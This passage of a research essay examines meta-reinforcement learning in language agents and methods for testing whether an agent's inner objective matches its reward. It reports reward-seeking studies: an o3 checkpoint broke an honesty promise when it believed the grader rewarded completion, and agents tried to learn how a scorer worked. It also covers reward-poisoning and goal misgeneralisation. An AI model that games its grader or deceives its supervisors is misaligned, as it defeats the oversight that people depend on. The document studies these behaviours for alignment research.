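A bandit has no separate episodes, so these experiments do not test whether an agent can use a failed attempt to prepare for the next one. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained language models for this purpose. Their method, LaMer, is close to RL², but it keeps the memory as text:

1. The agent attempts a task. If it succeeds, the trial ends.
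2. If it fails, a prompt tells it to write a reflection that identifies its mistakes and sets out a better plan.
3. The task starts again from the same initial state. The agent's context now includes the earlier attempt and the reflection.
4. The trial ends after three attempts at most. Training credits each action with the rewards from its own attempt and, at a discount, with those from later attempts. It also trains the written reflection, using the reward from the next attempt.

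The discount between attempts, γ, determines whether exploring pays. Suppose that a direct attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 every time. An exploratory first attempt succeeds with probability only 0.2, but raises the chance of success in later attempts to 0.8. If a success is worth 1, the expected discounted reward of a trial is:

| Discount factor γ | Direct attempts | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
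| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Here, exploring first is better when γ is above about 0.51. Jiang and colleagues used 0.6 as their default. Among the values they tried, intermediate ones such as 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and in Webshop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that fits a description. In MineSweeper, where the agent must uncover safe squares without hitting hidden mines, 0.9 worked better.

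They compared LaMer with prompting alone and with several ordinary reinforcement learning methods, which score each attempt separately. All used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. LaMer and the ordinary methods used the same number of attempts per update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts must run one after another. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest of the ordinary methods, and shows the percentage of tasks solved at least once within the given number of attempts.

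| Task | GiGPO, 1 attempt | GiGPO, 3 attempts | GiGPO with memory, 3 attempts | LaMer, 1 attempt | LaMer, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt but much better by the third, as one would expect of an agent that explores first. Giving GiGPO's agent access to earlier attempts and reflections closed at most part of the gap, and slightly lowered its score in Webshop. LaMer's advantage therefore comes largely from training with this memory, and partly from having it at test time.

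Within three attempts, the prompting baselines solved at most 12.9% of tasks in any of the three environments, so instructing this small model to reflect was not enough. The method also helped Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which solved 65.6% of MineSweeper tasks within three attempts, compared with 42.2% for GiGPO, and 20.3% of Sokoban tasks, compared with 6.3%.

### Learning from failure or trying something else

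A higher success rate within three attempts does not prove that the agent learned from its failures. Suppose three plans look equally good and only one works. An agent that always picks the same plan solves a third of such tasks, however often it tries. An agent with no memory that picks a plan at random each time solves 33% within one attempt, 56% within two and 70% within three. Only an agent that remembers which plans have failed reaches 67% within two and 100% within three, but random choice alone would produce more than half of that improvement.

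Jiang and colleagues treat variety in an agent's attempts at a task as a sign of exploration. They measured how evenly the attempts spread over different sequences of states and actions. The untrained model's attempts varied most, followed by LaMer's and then those of agents from ordinary training. But the untrained model rarely solved a task, so variety alone does not mean that an agent is gathering useful information.

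The contents of the memory provide better evidence. When the agent's memory held only its past attempts, it solved 34.8% of Sokoban levels within three attempts, fewer than GiGPO's agent solved without any memory. With only the reflections, it solved 56.4%. In MineSweeper the figures were 69.5% and 80.5%. Variety might still explain part of the difference, since a reflection can prompt the agent to try something new even if its diagnosis is wrong. Researchers could test this by giving the agent a reflection from a different task and seeing whether it still improved.

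The tasks also differ in what there is to explore. Nothing is hidden in Sokoban, so the agent learns from a failed attempt only that its plan was bad. In MineSweeper, it has to uncover squares to learn where the mines are, which makes the task closer to a bandit or a maze with a hidden target. LaMer's lead over GiGPO is also largest in MineSweeper.

LaMer kept its lead on harder versions of the games it was trained on. In the hardest tests, with more boxes or more mines, it was ahead by about 10 percentage points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper. Jiang and colleagues also trained agents on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and tested them on two others. LaMer solved 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object and putting it somewhere, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On tasks with two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. Training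 had included heating objects, so the new chores were similar to familiar ones.

### Opponents with weaknesses

In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on games in which the opponent's strategy is the hidden part of the task. In each trial, the agent plays several episodes against one opponent without being told which strategy the opponent follows. In tic-tac-toe, the training opponents include tree-search programs, players with preferred patterns and random players. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, they range from conservative to aggressive.

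MAGE rewards improvement between episodes. If the agent's results in three episodes are R₁, R₂ and R₃, its rewards are R₁, R₂ − R₁ and R₃ − R₂, which add up to R₃. The agent can therefore lose early games without penalty if this helps it win the last one, much as in E-RL², which leaves the exploring episodes unscored. In practice, MAGE also discounts later episodes, so an early success still adds to the total reward.

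When an agent trains against many opponents, its wins against weak players are easy, and comparing them with losses to strong players would reinforce whatever the agent happened to do against the weak ones. MAGE therefore compares only games against the same opponent. When Yang and colleagues mixed opponents within a comparison group, the final success rate in tic-tac-toe fell from 67.2% to 54.7%.

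| Method | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | ALFWorld | Sokoban | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with reflection | 24.2 | 64.8 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 3.9 |
| GiGPO | 41.4 | 65.6 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 79.7 |
| LaMer | 60.2 | 59.4 | 89.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| MAGE | 67.2 | 65.6 | 91.4 | 77.3 | 100.0 |

The figures are final success rates in per cent. In tic-tac-toe, both methods that assign credit across episodes beat ordinary training by a wide margin. Kuhn poker provides almost no evidence of exploitation, since prompting alone comes within a percentage point of the theoretical maximum of 65.6%. Yang and colleagues also tested the agents against stronger opponents not met in training. MAGE's draw rate against a better tree-search program rose from 81.2% to 100%. This shows that MAGE could defend itself, but an opponent that rarely makes mistakes has few weaknesses to exploit.

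As in the LaMer experiments, the main measure counts a task as solved if the agent has succeeded in at least one episode so far. This figure cannot fall with further attempts, so a rising curve is weaker evidence of learning than it looks.

The two groups also got different results for LaMer. Yang and colleagues found that it did worse than GiGPO in Sokoban and Webshop, while Jiang and colleagues had found it clearly better in both. Among other differences between the tests, Yang and colleagues turned on the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, while Jiang and colleagues turned it off during training. Assigning credit across episodes seems to help in some set-ups, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

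### Games absent from training

A stricter test of learning is to give the agent games it has never played. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They tested the models on mazes, which the agent could see only one square at a time, and on Mastermind, where the player guesses a hidden sequence. Each trial had three episodes, and their training method, ORBIT, rewarded the number of episodes in which the agent succeeded.

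They report success separately for each episode, which avoids the problem with cumulative scores. The table shows the results for the model with 8 billion parameters. The last two columns give the average number of new states the agent visited after failing in all earlier episodes.

| Training | Maze, third episode | Mastermind, third episode | New states in episode 2 | New states in episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
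| None | 22% | 27% | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% | 4.69 | 1.48 |

ORBIT's success rate rose from episode to episode in both games, while the rate with ordinary training soon levelled off or fell. But ordinary training also produced most of the increase in new states. The two differed more in success, which suggests that assigning credit across episodes mainly taught the agent to make better use of what it found.

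These games may be more familiar to the model than they seem. Wordle and Mastermind both require the player to deduce a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess, and the model has probably read about all of these games. The prompt also told the model that the task would stay the same and to use information from earlier episodes. The transfer is still better evidence of a general ability than success on new levels of a game the model was trained on.

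The trained 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, a much more capable general model, on average across the two games. Larger ORBIT models improved most in the third episode. In the first episode, the 14-billion-parameter model could do worse than a smaller one. Lin and colleagues suggest that it may have been using this episode to explore.

Newer general models have made rapid progress in unfamiliar environments. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts agents into new interactive games without instructions, so they have to learn what their moves do by trying them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The poor results of the bandit tests in 2024 and 2025 therefore do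 not show what the strongest current models can do.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes observations to a model, manages its context and carries out its actions. The lower score was obtained with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every provider's model and so allows fair comparisons. The higher score was obtained with a harness with context-management features that OpenAI designed. Because the model was the same, the gap shows how strongly success can depend on what an agent keeps in its context, as it did when GPT-4 received a summary of its bandit pulls.

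Neither score shows how the model solved the games. It might have tested its controls one by one, inferred the rules and then compared plans, or it might have recognised mechanics from games it already knew. To find out, researchers would have to examine its actions and reasoning, and ideally its activations. What an agent tries to discover is a separate question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation seemed driven mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

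### Search in written reasoning

When a model writes down several options and compares them before it acts, part of the search is visible. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an optimiser must search internally, and it is debatable whether written reasoning is internal. The model can write down one step and read it before producing the next, so no single forward pass has to contain the whole search. One could therefore say that the search takes place in the text and the network supplies only the steps.

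However, a recurrent network's hidden state also carries partial results from one step to the next, and nobody regards it as outside the agent. Written reasoning has the same function if later choices depend on it. It seems more sensible to count written reasoning as part of the agent and then ask whether it contains a search. Otherwise, the classification would depend on whether people can read the agent's memory.

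Whether an agent's written reasoning amounts to search varies from case to case. Chen and colleagues' model that imitates UCB calculations writes down a score for each of five arms and picks the highest. On a literal reading of the 2019 definition, this is a search whose explicit objective is the UCB score. But the search is as small as that of the bandit program with running estimates, and the training examples spelled out every step. LaMer prompts the agent to find its mistakes and write a single improved plan, which is closer to repairing a plan than to comparing several. In a maze, Lin and colleagues' agent recalled that going up had failed and wrote, "This time, I will explore right instead." That reasoning needs a memory and a rule for trying something different, but no comparison of complete routes.

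Language models have also learned from many written examples of people weighing options. If a trained agent reasons in this way, reward may only have made an existing behaviour more frequent. Such an agent could still be a mesa-optimiser, because the 2019 definition does not depend on where a search comes from. But the agent would be weak evidence that reward alone can produce search in a network that starts with random weights, as RL² agents do.

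A written comparison also matters only if it determines the action. Schmied and colleagues tested this by asking the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to calculate UCB scores and act on them. The model identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. Even when it did, most of its actions were greedy (58% or 64%; the paper gives both figures), meaning it picked the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried. It chose the arm its calculation favoured in only 21% of cases. Reading only the calculations would therefore give the false impression that the model was following UCB.

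Chen and colleagues found smaller mismatches after training. The altered formula described their model's choices better than UCB did, but the model made arithmetic errors and did not always follow the formula. When it didn't, it picked the arm with the highest average more than 86% of the time. Another version, trained on UCB calculations with rewards of 0 and 1, often miscalculated when rewards were negative and then did not act on the results. LaMer's reflections are not always coherent either. One example from MineSweeper recommends a square because it is not next to any uncovered square, then says it is next to one showing a 2.

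Written reasoning still affects what these agents do. Without it, the Gemma 2 models tried far fewer arms, and models trained without it barely matched an untrained model that reasoned in writing. Allowing longer reasoning during training improved results further. These results do not show that the content of the text guides the choice, because a longer answer also gives the network more forward passes to compute with. Sokoban agents likewise benefited from idle steps without writing anything.

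Researchers could separate these effects by, for example, swapping the scores of two arms in the model's written calculation just before it names its choice. If the choice switched to the other arm, the written scores would be guiding it. If the choice stayed the same, the model would have to rely on something else, such as the summary of past rewards or a computation in its activations.

An agent may still be searching even if its text doesn't compare any plans. The Sokoban agents held competing plans in their activations, and a language model might do the same while writing about only one of them.

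## Testing what the inner process aims at

Finding a search in an agent's text or activations would not show what the search aims at. On the bandit with the lamp, an agent could learn to rank the arms by brightness instead of payout without losing any reward in training. Researchers have proposed several ways to detect such a mismatch between an agent's aim and its reward, and have tried some of them, though rarely on RL² agents.

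### Why the objective can differ from the reward

The outer loop cannot correct an objective that matches the reward in every training task. In a new situation, the agent may then keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022).

A few tasks that separate the two objectives may not be enough to fix this. Suppose the lamp misleads in one training task in a thousand, and an agent guided by brightness loses 5 units of reward there. Its average loss is 0.005 per trial, which has little effect on the outer loop. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training that instead minimises the largest expected shortfall in any task, which for this agent is 5. The paper shows that a wrong goal can survive training that approximately minimises the average loss, but not training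 that approximately minimises the largest shortfall. In its grid-world experiments, methods that choose training tasks by shortfall were more robust than random sampling, although they did not always find the ideal policy. These methods also need a task generator that can produce a misleading lamp.

Exploration is not evidence that an agent has the wrong objective. In the safe-arm bandit, testing the unknown arm is part of the best strategy for maximising payout, and an agent guided by brightness would test it too. Exploration can cause damage, as with the robot in a real kitchen, but even a perfectly inner-aligned agent will cause that damage if the reward doesn't account for it. To learn about the objective, an experimenter has to see how the agent uses what it has found when the reward and the suspected substitute, such as brightness, favour different actions.

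### Changing the reward that the agent sees

In 2019, Hubinger proposed training an agent that sees its last reward as part of its observations, then changing the displayed reward at test time. The experimenter would measure how far the agent keeps pursuing the original reward and how far it switches to the displayed one. For comparison, he suggested an agent that sees no reward and another that sees in advance what each action would earn.

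If training has stored the objective in the weights, Hubinger expects the agent either to keep scoring well on the old reward or to score badly on both the old and new rewards. If the agent reads its objective from the input, it should score well on the new reward and badly on the old one. Such an agent might aim at whatever the signal stands for, which would make it easy to redirect, or it might follow the signal only as a means to another end, such as avoiding changes to its weights. The experiment would not distinguish these two cases, because the agent would follow the new signal in both.

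RL² agents are well suited to this kind of test because they have a memory and already receive their rewards as input. In transformer versions, as Rentschler and Roberts describe, the network's input is the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, so an experimenter can change one past reward and leave the rest of the sequence intact.

However, a bandit is a poor task for this experiment. In the safe-arm bandit with ten pulls, inverting the display for the unknown arm makes a good arm show 0 and a bad arm show 1. The agent tests the unknown arm first. If the arm is good, the agent sees 0 and switches to the safe arm, earning 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. If the arm is bad, the agent sees 1 and stays, earning nothing. The average real payout falls from 7.7 to 3.2, while the average displayed total remains 7.7.

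By Hubinger's criterion, this agent reads its objective from the input, but two other programs would make the same choices. One is the fixed rule from the earlier comparison of four programs, which has no objective, if its input is the display. The other is a planner that pursues the real payout, because the display was always accurate in training and the planner has no other evidence. The arms differ only in what they pay, so the weights have no target to store other than reward.

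In a maze, the weights can store a goal, such as reaching the target. Suppose the target is a distinctive object, and at test time the experimenter displays the reward at a red door instead. In the second episode, an agent that has stored "reach the target" should walk to the target, while one that relies on the displayed reward should return to the door. This would show where the agent gets its goal, but not that it searches, since returning to where a high number appeared requires only a simple habit.

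To tell whether an agent pursues the displayed number or trusts it as a measurement, an experimenter must give it evidence that the display is wrong, and the agent must know how to use that evidence. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained a transformer to infer the best action from records in which attackers, who learned alongside it, had falsified the rewards. The transformer clearly outperformed standard bandit algorithms, including some designed for corrupted rewards. Training can therefore teach a network to treat displayed rewards as fallible evidence. An experimenter could give such a network a record that shows high rewards for an arm along with signs of falsification, and see whether it avoids that arm.

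An agent may also fail to pursue a new reward because it lacks the skill. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated walker in 10,000 environments, rewarding it only for walking. In new environments, the agent matched ordinary meta-training on that reward and close variants of it, and it pursued quite different rewards in a separate mode designed for them. A version for robot arms adapted to a new goal-reaching reward but failed on five unfamiliar manipulation tasks in both modes. Experimenters should therefore check that an agent can do what a new reward requires before concluding that it has stored its old objective.

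### False scores in a language model's context

Researchers have altered the rewards shown to language models, where the record of past attempts is plain text. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave a model the same task together with all its earlier answers and their numerical scores. The answers improved as the record grew, and the researchers concluded that the model can optimise the score.

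Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested that conclusion by inverting every score, drawing the scores at random, or leaving them out, in separate conditions. The tasks were two sets of programming problems, scored by the share of tests the code passes, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters improved in all three conditions, nearly as much as with true scores.

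Kwon and colleagues then held the record constant by giving six models the same five attempts with different scores attached. They counted a case as reward-sensitive if true scores gave a better result than random scores, inverted scores and no record. Only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem qualified. In 213 the model did not improve even with true scores, and in 133 it improved but did at least as well with false ones. This count probably understates the effect of the scores, because a tie counts against sensitivity. If the scores had no effect and ties never occurred, true scores would still beat both kinds of false score in about a third of the cases with improvement. The observed share was under 10%, so ties must have been common.

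Their measurements of repetition are more informative. They gave the Qwen model ten earlier attempts at a programming problem and counted how often it reproduced the worst and the best of them.

| What the model saw | Repeats the worst attempt | Repeats the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
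| The same, with that attempt's score inverted | 3.0% | 1.6% |

The scores shifted the model's behaviour in the expected direction, but only slightly. Seeing a failed attempt made the model more likely to repeat it, even with its low score attached. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record raised its repetition rate from 3.0% to 13.2%, far more than any change in the scores did. When the researchers replaced the attempts with written summaries of what had gone wrong, the model repeated old attempts less often than it did with no record. This fits Jiang and colleagues' result that reflections alone helped their agent more than the raw attempts did.

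A model can also be right to ignore a false score. The prompt states the programming task, so a model that aims to solve it and can judge code for itself should disregard a score of 0 on a correct program. But Kwon and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't why the model ignored the scores. Attempts with shuffled lines helped about as much as intact ones. This suggests that the model was imitating the general form of the attempts without checking whether they worked, in which case the scores were still not its objective.

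Kwon and colleagues tested no models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context, and they exclude such models from their conclusions. The agents from Jiang's and Lin's groups might respond quite differently, because their training rewarded them for using earlier results. Nobody seems to have published results from the same manipulation on those agents or on an RL² agent.

### False beliefs about the grader

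A capable language model may recognise a false score as a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this by changing what the model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They trained it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that describe what the grader rewards. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model could not copy such behaviour from them.

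Early experiments gave ambiguous results because the documents described only one party's preference. A model that reads that the grader prefers a certain coding style may infer that users prefer it too, and adopt the style for their sake. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required the style and reasoned that the leadership would support the law. Similarly, an RL² agent with an inverted display may take the display as evidence of the real payout.

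Højmark and colleagues therefore taught one copy of the model that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and taught a second copy the reverse. If the first copy uses A more often than the second does, the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. They checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

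They then applied it to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest but can complete the work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
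|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint depended much more on what it believed the grader rewards. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while comparisons without the grader changed relatively little. These results come from intermediate checkpoints, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party.

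This is the clearest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on the reward process and not on what its developers want. A stored list of reactions cannot easily explain it, since the model had to apply a newly learned fact to tasks that the documents did not describe. However, the model could be following a general rule of working out what the grader likes and then doing it, which would not require it to compare plans. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also covers both a model that pursues approval for its own sake and one that pursues it to protect another goal.

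### Rewards that arrive in the next episode

Hubinger's second proposal was to give the agent an action that raises its reward only in the next episode, and to measure how often the agent uses it. Some approaches to safe AI depend on systems that optimise only for the current episode, so it is important to know when training produces agents that also optimise for later episodes.

An RL² agent is meant to look ahead to later episodes of its trial, so the test would have to use an action that earns reward only in the next trial.

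A critic objected that an agent exploiting such an action might be doing what its training scheme selects for. He imagined a scheme that leaves an agent unchanged after a successful episode and randomises its weights after a failure. Suppose one type of agent prepares for later episodes and succeeds 95% of the time, while another doesn't prepare and succeeds 90% of the time. The first type lasts 20 episodes on average and the second lasts 10. If random weights produce both types equally often, the first type will be present for twice as many episodes as the second, even though the scheme scores each episode separately.

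Hubinger agreed that one could call this a failure of outer alignment, but he considered it an important safety problem either way. He later argued that the designers have chosen the wrong objective if the training scheme selects agents by their performance across episodes, but that inner alignment has failed if the agent looks beyond the episode without such selection. He thought the second case plausible because an agent that already values later rewards might naturally continue to do so past an artificial episode boundary. The counterargument is that gradient descent on one episode at a time should remove any behaviour that sacrifices reward in that episode.

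Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran small experiments on this question in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices.

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with a discount factor of 0, so that only the current reward counted. With an ordinary policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of actions that earned more, the agent almost always learned to defect, as they intended.

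They then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains several agents in parallel and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, even when the outer loop intervened after every step and judged them by a single reward. An agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5. A different outer loop, which maximised the sum of rewards over an interval, produced cooperation only if the interval was longer than one step.

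Agents sometimes cooperated even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, again with a discount factor of 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It rarely switched between cooperating and defecting, so its estimates did not reflect the immediate gain from defecting.

They also ran a prediction task in which the best forecast for each of two quantities is 0. Forecasting slightly more than 0.5 for the second quantity removes all variation in the first at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces it later by σ², the variance of the first quantity. Ordinary training learned to forecast 0, while population-based training often learned to forecast above 0.5 for the second quantity. In a simulated news service, population-based training predicted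 users' clicks more accurately than ordinary training but also changed the users' interests more.

These experiments show that the choice of training algorithm can determine whether a system sacrifices present reward for later reward, but not that the trained agent has an objective that extends into the future. In the cooperation task, the agent's whole policy is one number, the probability of defecting. The agent has no memory and does not compare plans, so its cooperation is a tendency that training has selected or failed to remove. Krueger and colleagues' outer loop also differs from meta-training because it tunes agents on one task instead of training an agent to adapt to many.

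One proposed remedy rotates the agents among copies of the environment, so that each agent's sacrifice benefits the next one to arrive. In most set-ups, this brought cooperation close to the level seen without an outer loop, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

A version for RL² agents could offer a button that slightly lowers reward in the current trial and raises all payouts in the next. The outer loop would score each trial separately and never select agents for their results in later trials, which would answer the critic's objection. Hubinger also suggested giving the agent enough information for even a naive planner to discover the opportunity. The experimenter could display the button's immediate loss and later gain, and vary both. If an agent pressed the button only when the gain exceeded the loss, including for values absent from training, its behaviour would be hard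 to explain as a habit of pressing buttons, though a threshold formula could still produce the same choices without a search.

### An agent that followed a bad guide

In the best-known example of a wrong goal in reinforcement learning, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The agent did not need to learn about a new task within a trial, so the result provides little evidence about inner learners.

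Shah and colleagues describe a much closer case, using an agent built by another group. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The order changes randomly between episodes, so each episode is a trial in the sense of RL². The agent gets a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and it receives its past rewards as input. In training, a partner sometimes visits the spheres in the right order and may disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue alone.

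Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a partner that visits the spheres in a bad order and never leaves. The agent still navigated well, but it followed the partner, collected repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent that moves at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a loss of capability rather than a wrong goal.

This case is relevant to meta-trained agents because the agent had everything a learner needs: a memory, a learned ability to identify a hidden task, and access to its negative rewards. Evidently, an agent can receive rewards as input without using them to correct itself.

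We can explain the behaviour in at least three ways. The agent might search for routes that keep it close to the partner, which would be a mesa-objective that conflicts with the reward. It might have a habit of following any partner it sees. Or it might pursue the reward but hold a mistaken belief about the partner, since every partner in training was reliable. Suppose an agent initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to its partner being bad, and that a bad partner always leads it to a penalty while a good one does so 1% of the time. One penalty raises the probability to about 9%, and a second raises it to about 91%. But if the initial probability is exactly 0, as the agent's training tasks would justify, no number of penalties will change its belief, so a Bayesian learner with the right objective could follow the bad partner for ever.

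Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent if its behaviour accomplishes that goal well. They deliberately do not require the agent to search or to represent the goal internally, so the goal they identify is a behavioural objective in the earlier terms. Their definition also requires that the agent could do the intended task well after a little further training.

Two of their other examples show how easily a feature that rarely or never varied in training can become part of the goal. An agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone, while agents trained on 100-step games did not. In the other example, the language model Gopher was prompted with ten sample dialogues, each with exactly two unknown variables to ask about. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked, "What's 6?" It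 had learned to ask from the examples in its context, without reinforcement learning or any change to its weights.

More varied training often helps. The coin agent failed less often when more of its training levels had the coin in a random place, and the group that built the partner-following agent suggests training it with a wider range of partners. But better behaviour after such training would fit any of the three explanations, because varied partners can change an agent's beliefs and habits as well as its objective.

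### What to look for inside the agent

Internal evidence could distinguish the three explanations. Experimenters would first have to find where the partner-following agent stores the order of the spheres, then write the correct order into its memory while the bad partner is present, much as the Sokoban studies edited stored routes. An agent that followed the partner only as a guide to the reward should then leave it. An agent that aimed to stay near the partner, or followed it by habit, should keep following. To distinguish these last two, the experimenters could block the direct path to the partner and look for several possible routes in the agent's activations. If raising the stored score of one route made the agent take it, that would be good evidence that the agent was searching for a route rather than following by habit.

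The same approach would work for the bandit with the lamp. The experimenter would look for separate predictions of each arm's brightness and payout, then raise the predicted brightness of one arm and leave everything else unchanged. If the agent switched to that arm, brightness would be guiding its choice. Reading both predictions with a probe would not be enough to show which one the agent uses to choose.

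In the coin experiment, the network also estimated how much reward it would still earn. In one run, that estimate rose much more as the agent approached the end of the level than when it came near the coin, which suggests that the network had learned to associate reward with the end of the level rather than with the coin. But the agent does not use the estimate to choose actions, so the estimate could be wrong while the policy was right, or the reverse.

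Researchers have begun to make such interventions in large language models. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found a representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5, and that pushing the model's activations away from this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model therefore uses this representation. To call the grader's approval a mesa-objective, researchers would also have to find the alternatives the model compares and show that it ranks them by expected approval.
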